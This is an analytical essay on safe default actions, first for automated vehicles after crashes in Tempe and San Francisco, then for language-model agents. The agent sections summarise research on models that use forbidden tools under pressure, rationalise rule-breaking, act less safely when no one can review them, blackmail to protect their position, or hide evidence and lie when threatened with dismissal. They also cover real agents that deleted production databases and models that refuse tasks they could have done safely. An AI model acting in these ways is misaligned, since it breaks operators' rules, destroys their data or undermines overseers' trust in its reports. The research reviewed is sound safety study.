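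Before takeoff, airline pilots calculate a speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, they brake. If it fails above V1, they continue the takeoff, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway. They know in advance when the default changes from stopping to continuing, so they don't have to reconsider it in the few seconds after an engine fails.

Operators could mark a similar point in an agent's tasks. This is especially important if the agent has a shutdown timer like the one OpenAI describes, which might go off in the middle of a move. The operator would have to specify whether the agent should then finish the current step or restore the old arrangement, and allow enough time for either.

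A better design removes the stage at which stopping is dangerous. The agent can copy the files to the new disk, check the copies, switch the database over in one step and delete the originals last. Until the switch, it can stop at any moment and leave the database as it found it. This takes more time and disk space, so the operator has to arrange for the move to start well before the last 90 seconds.

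## Whether staying or swerving is safer: evidence from automated vehicles

Engineers who choose braking in the lane as a car's fallback assume that it usually does less harm than steering away. Davnall argues that, for a single car that will hit something either way, braking in a straight line is always less risky. If that is right, designers never have to compare the pedestrian in the road with the person on the pavement. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google, made a slightly weaker claim in 2016, that the answer was "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

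### Sharing grip between braking and steering

A tyre usually grips the road better while it rolls than while it slides. Its limiting friction is the greatest force it can supply before it starts to slide. Davnall compares this force to a budget that braking and steering both draw on. A car that steers hard must therefore brake less, or its tyres will skid.

A car that brakes less hits whatever is in its new path at a higher speed. In a study that Davnall cites, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h was more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h. A car that skids may also spin and hit something side-on. Sloping bonnets, which protect pedestrians, and crumple zones, which protect passengers, work best in a head-on impact. At 30 mph, a driver's risk of dying is about 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact on the driver's side.

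Davnall describes the braking and steering forces as simply adding up, which overstates the cost of a gentle turn. The two forces act at right angles, so the tyres can supply both as long as

*b*² + *a*² ≤ *F*²

where *b* is the car's braking deceleration, *a* is its sideways acceleration and *F* is the most the tyres can supply in any one direction. A car that uses 30% of its grip to steer can still use 95% to brake. If it uses 60% to steer, it can use 80% to brake.

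Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, and *F* is 8 metres per second squared. If the car brakes as hard as possible in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at about 13 mph. If it uses 60% of its grip to steer, it moves about 2.5 metres sideways over the same distance, which is probably enough to miss the pedestrian, but it is still travelling at 19 mph. The swerve prevents an injury if the car's new path is clear, but if someone is standing in it, the swerve moves the injury to another person and makes it worse.

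To swerve safely, an automated car needs information about what is beside it. Davnall lists hazards that could make a swerve disastrous, such as a ditch in the verge, a high kerb, a patch of poor grip or a person stepping out from behind a van. Because the car's sensors view a crowd from the side, they may detect only two of four people on the pavement. Davnall doubts that even an empty car on a straight road with flat verges and only one pedestrian in sight could establish that swerving was safe. Detailed maps might help, but someone would have to update them whenever a pothole formed.

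This epistemic reason for keeping to the default is much stronger against mounting the pavement than against moving into the next lane. A car's sensors have usually been monitoring the next lane for some time, the car has a map of it, and the surface is known to be fit for driving.

### Where steering may be better

Davnall limits the conclusion to cases where the car's brakes work and no other vehicle is involved. If a heavy truck is coming straight at the car, braking to a halt does little to soften the collision, and it may be safer to mount a low kerb and then stop. If a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a truck close behind, the car would do better to hit the tarpaulin than to brake so hard that the truck hits the car. Davnall still thinks hard braking is a reasonable general policy in such cases, partly because a slower car can turn more sharply if it has to.

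The more important limit is that both options must end in a collision. At higher speeds, steering is more often the only way to avoid one, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to steer around something grows roughly in proportion to it. With the same tyres as before, a car at 15 metres per second needs about 14 metres to stop, and about the same distance to move 2 metres sideways using 60% of its grip. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), it needs 56 metres to stop but only about 27 to move aside. These figures leave out the time needed to turn the wheel and straighten up again, so the real advantage of steering is smaller.

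Davnall calls it absurdly risky to swerve around an obstacle that a car would otherwise hit at over 50 mph. That judgement is reasonable if the obstacle is 15 metres away. But if the obstacle is 40 metres away and the next lane is empty, a car travelling at 67 mph could not stop in time but could move 2 metres sideways using less than a third of its tyres' grip.

Adams (1994), in *Review of the Literature on Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers*, found that human drivers who meet an obstacle tend to brake even where steering would have been more effective. Braking may still have been a reasonable choice, because researchers can establish afterwards that the next lane was clear, while the driver may not have had time to look. An automated vehicle that monitors every lane continuously has less reason to favor braking.

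Fleet-wide data do not settle whether automated vehicles should steer more. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo's data, its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. But this comparison does not separate emergencies where the car braked from those where it steered, and much of the difference could come from keeping to the speed limit and never looking at a phone.

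### Tempe, 2018: waiting for one second

Davnall assumes that the car has detected an imminent collision. In the best-documented fatal case, the car's software didn't do so until it was nearly too late. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the official report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, that was ample time to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her:

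| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

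Whenever its classification of her changed, the software did not use its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right around what it had classified as a stationary object. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the car would have steered in the direction she was going. By 1.2 seconds, the plan was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have helped. This supports Davnall's point about information, since a swerve based on a wrong prediction can take a car towards the person it is meant to avoid.

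Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. In this case it could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, distracted by her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of risks among the contributing factors.

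The default was therefore to keep driving and rely on a person to intervene, and a different default would probably have helped. The Volvo had its own automatic braking, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In 17 of them, its braking system avoided a collision by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

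However, removing the one-second wait would not have been enough by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit, starting to brake 1.2 seconds before the crash would still have left an impact speed of about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and raised the limit to four times its old value. With the new limit and the same maximum braking, the calculated impact speed is about 23 mph.

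Better perception would have helped more. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, correctly predicted that she would cross, and braked early enough to avoid her. Uber's engineers wrote that software knowing what had gone wrong, so the simulation is weaker evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

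### The harm from braking for nothing

Uber had a reason to worry about false alarms. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee as saying that more cautious software makes the ride safer but less comfortable, because it slams on the brakes unnecessarily more often. A needless stop also endangers the people in the car behind. Davnall points out that rear-end collisions usually happen at a low relative speed and that the law generally blames the driver behind, but whiplash can still be severe.

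Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB's total does not separate test vehicles that had braked for no reason from those waiting at a traffic light, so it cannot show how much harm unnecessary braking did.

How readily an automated vehicle should brake hard by default depends on how common false alarms are. Suppose a needless hard stop does 0.05 units of harm on average, and braking for a real pedestrian prevents 50. If the software raises 500 false alarms for every real emergency, braking every time does 25 units of harm and prevents 50. If it raises 2,000, braking every time does 100 units of harm and still prevents only 50, which is worse than never braking hard.

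Designers could instead reduce false alarms by improving perception, or make each one less harmful by having the car brake moderately while it checks. Moderate braking gives the driver behind more time to react and reduces the speed of a possible impact. Uber's car got neither benefit because it didn't brake during its one-second wait.

Uber reported that false alarms did not increase after it removed the wait. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen on a 45 mph road like the one in Tempe.

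### San Francisco, 2023: moving after a collision

In October 2023, a Cruise vehicle stopped for only a fraction of a second before dragging a pedestrian. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released an investigation by its outside lawyers, which included a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact because it relied on its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so low and close that the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The pullover was meant to take the car to the outermost lane. The car was already there, but a map error led the software to reject the position. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, until a slipping wheel triggered another stop.

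A different default would have been a simpler remedy than accurate perception or a correct map, though either of those might have prevented this. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. One of them saw from the video that the pedestrian had landed on the bonnet. If the car had stayed where it was for those few seconds, a person could have told it not to move. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote assistance after any collision the car detects. According to NHTSA, Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

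Koopman also suggests that Cruise's engineers may have chosen the original design to get the cars out of the way quickly, because the public had criticised the company for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. If so, their attempt to reduce one kind of harm to outsiders created a worse one.

The evidence about the first impact is less favourable to Cruise than the summary of Exponent's analysis implies. Exponent calculated that the Cruise vehicle would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, but it sent the command only 0.25 seconds before. The summary says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the other driver hit her, yet that happened 2.9 seconds before the Cruise vehicle reached her. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, since a person would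 have needed more than a second to react after she landed in the lane.

The car could also have been more cautious before anyone was hurt. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the other car then showed that they might collide, but the software did not account for what would happen after a collision. The car could have slowed down at either point without swerving or making an emergency stop.

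### San Francisco, 2025 and 2026: cars that stopped and waited

A rule of staying put until a person replies would have spared the pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, but a similar rule helped block the city's streets on December 20, 2025. A power cut that day affected nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights across it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that a backlog of requests formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

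Some Waymo cars took the cautious default during a San Francisco power outage and stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing human drivers to swerve around them, according to AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo was operating about 1,000 cars in the city and that tow-truck operators spent hours removing the stopped ones. The power cut had also disrupted mobile networks. Axios warns that after an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stationary cars could block the emergency services.

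The main error in this case was assuming that a person would always reply quickly, not misclassifying the scene. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could often handle them. But a check that barely delays one car can stop a whole fleet when many cars make it at once. Suppose that staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 5 a minute arrive, no car waits long, but if 30 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 10 each minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer.

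Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would proceed "more decisively". This should reduce the number of confirmation requests, though a more decisive car will occasionally cross when it should have asked. Waymo could also have cars request confirmation before they enter an intersection, and turn away or park if nobody answers within a set time. Stanford CIS adds that some of the stationary cars were blocking one another, so clearing them might have required moving particular cars first. A default that considers each car separately cannot work out which ones should move first.

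Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymos ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. A car with no charge cannot move, so neither better perception nor a better emergency rule would have helped, but keeping enough charge to reach a depot might have. Another Waymo caught fire because it kept going and drove over a lit firework. Recognising the firework would presumably have been enough to prevent this.

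*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Each car may have been right to stop, since driving into water of unknown depth could have been worse. It would probably have been better to keep the cars off those streets or pause the service sooner. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a wider pattern: Waymo's cars, now in 15 US cities, keep encountering situations for which they have no scripted response.

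### What incident reports leave out

Investigators write reports about crashes, and journalists write about traffic jams, but almost nobody writes about a car that braked in time to avoid hitting a child. If a default prevents 99 collisions and causes one, the public record may contain only the one it caused, and a reader could easily conclude that the default is dangerous. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is useful because it counts successes, but Waymo did not say how many cars got stuck, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

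The record is also lopsided because designers mostly program cars to brake. It contains many examples of harm from stopping, continuing or braking late, but hardly any of an automated vehicle swerving into someone. This is more likely because the cars seldom swerve than because swerving is safe. In one of the 37 incidents with Uber's test vehicles, an oncoming vehicle entered the lane, and the human operator took control, swerved and hit a parked car. This was probably better than a head-on collision, but no one can know whether the oncoming driver would have moved back in time.

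Some of these reports are more trustworthy than others. The NTSB is independent of the companies and had the Tempe car's data. Exponent worked for Cruise, and the public version of its analysis omits many details of how the software made decisions. Koopman advises readers to assume that the Cruise reports present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, they contain the timings that undermine the company's account of the first impact. The explanation of the power cut comes from Waymo itself.

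Companies hold better evidence than they publish. Uber's operators, for example, could mark each time they took control as critical or not. Researchers with access to such records could simulate near misses twice, once with the car braking and once with it steering, and compare the harm to everyone nearby. A fair comparison would require realistic simulated sensors. Volvo's simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In both Tempe and San Francisco, however, the car's software had lost track of where the pedestrian was.

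## How language-model agents behave under pressure

The vehicles in these incidents mostly went wrong because their software misjudged the scene. A language-model agent can also fail by breaking a rule to finish its task, even after describing its situation correctly and stating the rule that applies. Researchers test for this by blocking the permitted way of doing a job and leaving a forbidden way open.

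### A permitted tool that fails and a forbidden one that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested 12 language models in 979 scenarios involving cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring computing power. The agent has a task and two tools that, according to its instructions, could each complete it. The instructions warn the agent not to use one of the tools and explain what damage it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that it did not cause the error. The agent can then keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

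Each scenario runs six times, with a different kind of pressure each time:

- a closer deadline and costlier delays;
- financial losses for the organisation;
- a shortage of computing resources;
- threats to replace or restrict the agent;
- offers of influence and authority;
- signs that nobody is checking what the agent does.

An agent that has not used the forbidden tool receives up to 12 increasingly intense messages, with later ones coming from more senior people. On the time-pressure scale, deadlines range from more than six months away at the mildest level to less than an hour away at the most severe.

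Before receiving any pressure messages, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the end of the test, they had used it in 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under time pressure alone, the average was 46.4%. Averages for the other kinds of pressure ranged from 42.8% (offers of influence) to 49.0% (financial losses), so time pressure had about the same effect as the others.

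These averages probably overstate the effect of pressure. The 18.6% comes from an opening round of up to 12 turns, while the 46.9% counts any use of the forbidden tool over as many as 13 rounds and 156 turns. The agents had many more chances to break the rule, and the permitted tool kept failing. The last column below shows how often each model would have used the forbidden tool if it had kept its opening-round rate in all 13 rounds.

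| Model | Opening round, no messages | All rounds, time pressure | 13 rounds at the opening rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 39% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool more often than this calculation predicts. But the calculation is too simple, because an agent that has refused ten times will probably refuse again. Pressure may well have affected the other models too, but the results don't separate its effect from that of repeated failure. Researchers could separate them by giving some agents the same number of rounds with neutral messages. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which tests whether agents follow rules in simulated economies, also criticizes earlier long-running benchmarks for lacking a matched control for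 sustained pressure.

More than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a message, which is some evidence that the messages mattered. However, GPT-4o gave up in about half of its rounds and each new message restarted it, so a polite request to continue might have had the same effect.

Many violations also happened too early to be explained by haste. On average, 58% of a model's violations happened before the second message, when the agent had been under no pressure or only the mildest kind.

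When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models correctly answered no in more than 99% of scenarios. Stating the rule more clearly would therefore probably not have helped much.

Changing the tools' names made more difference. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, average use rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the warnings were the same. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. As a simple precaution, a company could name its agent's delete command "destroy_files_permanently" rather than "clean_up_disk", though it should not rely on the name to prevent a deletion.

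### Deadlines in words and on a clock

The deadlines in PropensityBench exist only in the messages the agent reads. An agent told that it has an hour left can reason for as long as it could without a deadline, and nothing happens when the hour ends. In Realtime-Bench, by contrast, events continued while the models were reasoning.

A stated deadline may push an agent to act when it should hold back, while a real one may expire before the agent decides. A database agent with 90 seconds left faces both risks, because the alert is urgent and the agent has little time to reason. Good results on a test of one kind of deadline are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle the other. Test designers could combine the two by enforcing a real time limit while a forbidden but effective command is available.

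Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model agents whose work ends when their resources run out. They find that the threat of running out can make a rational agent either seek or avoid risks, and that its incentives may then differ from the interests of the person it works for.

For example, suppose a database agent's task counts as failed unless it frees enough space within 30 seconds. Moving files is safe but takes 40 seconds. Deleting files takes 5 seconds and has a one in five chance of freeing enough space, but it may destroy another team's work. An agent whose only goal is to complete the task will delete the files, because the safe option is certain to fail, even though the company may prefer a crash to the risk of losing that work. The choice follows from the agent's goal rather than from haste, so a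 better estimate of the damage won't change it unless the goal also takes damage into account.

An agent may conceal its actions when it is threatened. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that manages a company's financial records and will be dismissed if the company keeps making losses. Under this kind of threat, some models manipulated data, hid the evidence and kept denying it when shown proof. This would be especially harmful during an emergency, because the engineer who takes over needs an accurate record of what the agent has changed.

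### Better reasoning and better excuses

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Hengle Jiang and Ke Tang study cases where a user's request conflicts with a rule. In one scenario, the user has to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m. and the rules forbid air travel. The agent searches for trains, finds that the fastest will arrive five hours late, and decides to book a flight as an exception. Without any urgent wording, the same agent also finds no permitted way to meet the request, but it apologises and refuses. This is a cleaner comparison than the one in PropensityBench, though it is only an illustration.

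Jiang and Tang tested five models on travel planning, web browsing, tool use and a medical task. They measured the share of rules each agent followed. They also had GPT-4o rate, on a scale from 0 to 5, how far the agent's reasoning acknowledged a rule and then argued for overriding it.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Rationalisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
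| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 4.6 |

Jiang and Tang concluded that the smaller models mostly lost track of the rules, while the more capable ones used their reasoning to justify breaking them. GPT-4o also achieved its goal more often under high pressure (69.0%, up from 60.9%), which fits the idea that it broke rules to succeed. The rationalisation scores should be treated with some caution, because GPT-4o was the judge and its own reasoning received the highest score. Jiang and Tang checked the judge's scores against human ratings on only a small sample.

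GPT-4o followed more rules under high pressure than the three smaller models did under low pressure, so a weaker model is not necessarily safer. It is also unclear whether more capable models decline more under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about a third of its compliance, while GPT-4o and the tiny Qwen3-8B each lost about a quarter.

Asking an agent to criticise its own plan before acting did not help much. GPT-4o's drop in compliance grew from 16.6 to 18.0 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's shrank from 13.0 to 12.2. These results suggest that reflection alone is not a safeguard, though the evidence that it is harmful comes from a small change in one model.

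Jiang and Tang prefer to shield the planner from signals of urgency, which helped some models more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance under high pressure rose from 46.8% to 55.8%, but GPT-4o's rose only from 54.5% to 56.1%. Shielding also removes information the planner needs in a real emergency, because a disk that will fill in 90 seconds calls for a different response than one that will fill next week. A company could instead have a script handle the urgent step of pausing the runaway job, so that the planner would only have to compare possible repairs.

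### Noticing a risk and acting on it

The instructions in PropensityBench tell the agent which tool is dangerous. In practice, an agent usually has to notice the danger itself. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using records of agents at work. They cut each record off just before a risky decision and asked 20 models for their next thought and action. Then they changed one detail at a time. In one record, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. In the altered version, the computer is running an intensive-care monitor instead of video-editing software.

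How often agents acted unsafely depended most on whether there was a safe way to do what the user asked. When there was one, the leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When there was none, and the agent should have refused, asked for confirmation or suggested something else, the rate was 27% to 40%. For general open-weight models, which are released for anyone to run, the rates were 12% to 22% when there was a safe way and 58% to 83% when there was not.

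A panel of language models judged these results. On a sample of cases, a larger panel agreed with human reviewers about safety 79% of the time, which is too low for comparing models whose scores differ by a few points. But the gap between tasks with and without a safe option appeared in all 20 models.

For the database, this suggests that an agent will probably behave well if it can pause the job or move some files, but will be much less reliable if only deletion would work. The company can improve the odds by making sure a safe option exists. It shouldn't ignore the easier cases, though. If 5 in every 100 risky tasks have no safe option, and the agent acts unsafely in 33% of those and 6% of the rest, it will make about 1.7 unsafe choices in the hard cases and 5.7 in the easier ones.

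Agents also acted less safely when no one could stop them. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had behaved safely and removed the chance for someone to review the action before it took effect. In 45 of them (52%), the model's next action was unsafe. Increasing the number of people or systems affected led to unsafe actions in only 18% of cases. In one example, models at first held back from sharing customers' personal data outside the company, but shared it once the user had approved this in advance and could no longer be reached.

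Although the advance approval may have changed what the agent was entitled to do, an agent's caution matters most when its engineer is asleep and nobody can review its next command. Designers who test an agent only under supervision may therefore get an overly favourable result.

The models usually acted more safely when their reasoning identified the risk. Unsafe actions occurred most often when a model missed the risk and did what the user had asked. But even when the small model Llama-3.1-8B explicitly described the likely harm, about half of its actions were still unsafe. Better warnings should help an agent that misses risks, but an agent that recognizes a risk and proceeds anyway needs a technical limit.

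AURA-Eval included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than any model in PropensityBench, though developers have since released stronger ones. It found that fairly recent models still took unsafe actions. Its tasks differed from PropensityBench's and had no deadline, so comparing the two benchmarks' rates would not show whether newer models resist time pressure better than older ones.

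### Letting the agent stop or ask

Agents may break rules because their instructions give them no acceptable way to fail. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this by telling agents they could quit. The 144 simulated tasks had vague instructions. In one, the agent was asked to move a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses.

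Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Mentioning that the agent could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling it that it must quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action, raised the score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
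|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

The average loss of helpfulness was small, but it varied between models. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average in the six proprietary models, which gained the most safety, and rose slightly in the open models, several of which hardly ever quit. Claude Sonnet 4, however, became much safer with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-5 was already fairly safe without the instruction and seldom used the option to quit, which is some evidence that newer models need the instruction less.

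These results are less useful for emergencies, because the safety score covers only the risks of the actions an agent takes. An agent that quits immediately gets the maximum score of 3. One of the simulated tools is an emergency dispatch system, where an agent could quit, leave a caller without an ambulance and still score 3. The instruction is better than the score, because it tells agents not to quit if a definitely safe action is available or if they can safely gather more information. A database agent following it would check which files are in use before giving up. But if every repair carried some risk, the agent would have to quit, however much damage the crash would do.

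Bonagiri and colleagues see quitting as a first step and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and stopping. Wiser Human, which develops safeguards for AI agents, tested a related idea in an Anthropic scenario where a model can blackmail someone to protect its position. It tried giving ten models an approved channel for raising concerns, along with reminders about compliance. The best combination reduced the blackmail rate from 38.7% to 0.85% without retraining.

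This is a large effect, but it comes from one scenario in which blackmail is plainly wrong and raising a concern is a good substitute. In the database case, raising a concern helps only if it reaches someone who can act before the disk fills. A company could make the channel for raising concerns more useful by connecting it to an automatic response. For instance, an urgent request might pause the newest job for ten minutes and call a second engineer, which would give the agent an approved way to gain time.

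### Repairs that made things worse

Real incidents resemble these experiments in that an agent meets an obstacle and has access to a powerful way around it. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service was down for 13 hours in some regions of mainland China. According to a report by The Verge, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. A blog post in the same database describes this as an attempt to fix a problem.

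Amazon disputes the explanation. In a statement in the AI Incident Database, it says the interruption was brief and resulted from user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. Both accounts could be partly right, because an agent can do this kind of damage only if it chooses a drastic repair and has permission to carry it out.

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 also began as a repair. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent used an access token that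 was more powerful than the company had realised.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his complaint that the cloud provider let a single call delete a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume. The Verge adds that the data was eventually recovered and warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account. The agent's explanation of its motives is particularly weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible confession even if it doesn't describe what caused the error.

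In other cases, the agent was less clearly attempting a repair. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted a developer's files at that speed. At more than 460 files a second, even someone watching the screen would struggle to stop the agent before it did serious damage.

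Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents were short of time. An engineer who found that a test system had the wrong credentials could have waited until the next morning to fix it. Removing deadlines from the agents' instructions would therefore probably not have prevented these losses. Limiting their permissions or having the cloud provider require confirmation would have been more effective.

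These reports, like those on vehicles, do not give a failure rate. They also do not show that human engineers would have done better with the same permissions.

### Losses from doing nothing

All of these incidents involve harm from acting, as do the 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the security vendor Cyera of cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. A collection on that subject will leave out agents that could have prevented a loss but did nothing.

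Losses from inaction are also harder to identify. Suppose the database agent sends its alert, nobody replies, and the server crashes. The logs contain no destructive command, so the engineers will probably blame the runaway job or the colleague who slept through the alert. They may never ask whether the agent could have paused the job. To blame the agent, they would have to show that it knew of a safe repair, had permission to make it and had enough time, whereas after a deletion they only need to find the command.

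Publicity adds to the imbalance. News outlets are more likely to report that an AI deleted a company's database than that one failed to prevent a crash, which might have happened without any AI. The company may also see no reason to disclose that the agent didn't act, particularly if it had told the agent to wait.

Researchers' tests have a similar gap. The quitting study gives an agent that does nothing the highest safety score, and PropensityBench treats giving up as a good result, which is reasonable when the only effective tool is forbidden. AURA-Eval also checks whether agents refuse tasks they could have done safely. The leading models rarely refused such tasks, but open-weight models with extra safety training refused them more often than other open-weight models. This is evidence of excessive caution, but the test measures unfinished tasks rather than disasters an agent could have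 averted.

If tests count only the harm from acting, developers can raise an agent's score by making it more passive. A better test would also count the harm from waiting. With the earlier figures, the agent would lose 100 points if the server crashed, 200 if it deleted files that were in use, and none if it paused the job in time. An agent that always quit or always deleted files would then score badly.

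Companies could collect similar evidence from their own systems by recording every fault in which the agent had a possible repair but waited, then replaying each one on a copy of the server with the repair carried out. Simply comparing the faults where the agent acted with those where it waited would be misleading, because a sensible agent acts mainly when the repair looks easy.

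## How people and language models judge harm from staying and from acting

People often judge harm from intervening more harshly than equal harm from keeping to the default. This judgement may be sound if causing harm is worse than allowing it. It may instead reflect a useful expectation that helps others predict what an agent will do, or a bias that people would correct if they saw the same choice described differently. Designers have reason to respect a sound judgement and to plan around an expectation, but not to copy a bias into thousands of machines.

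### Braking in lane when the odds are known or unknown

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people about a scenario almost identical to the vehicle case. The car can either make an emergency stop in its lane or swerve and stop on the pavement, where it may hit a bystander.

According to Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, the first experiment had 872 participants and set the chance of hitting the pedestrian at 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants learned that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others that the car could not estimate it. More than 85% preferred the car to stay in its lane, and about 70% did when the risk to the bystander was unknown.

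Someone who only wanted to minimise harm would give many of the same answers. When the risks were 20% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander, staying was safer, and nobody chose to swerve. When both risks were 50%, neither option was safer, but participants still found staying more acceptable. The case with an 80% risk to the pedestrian and a 50% risk to the bystander is a stronger test of a preference for staying, because swerving was safer. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see staying as a reasonable default even when it does not minimise expected loss.

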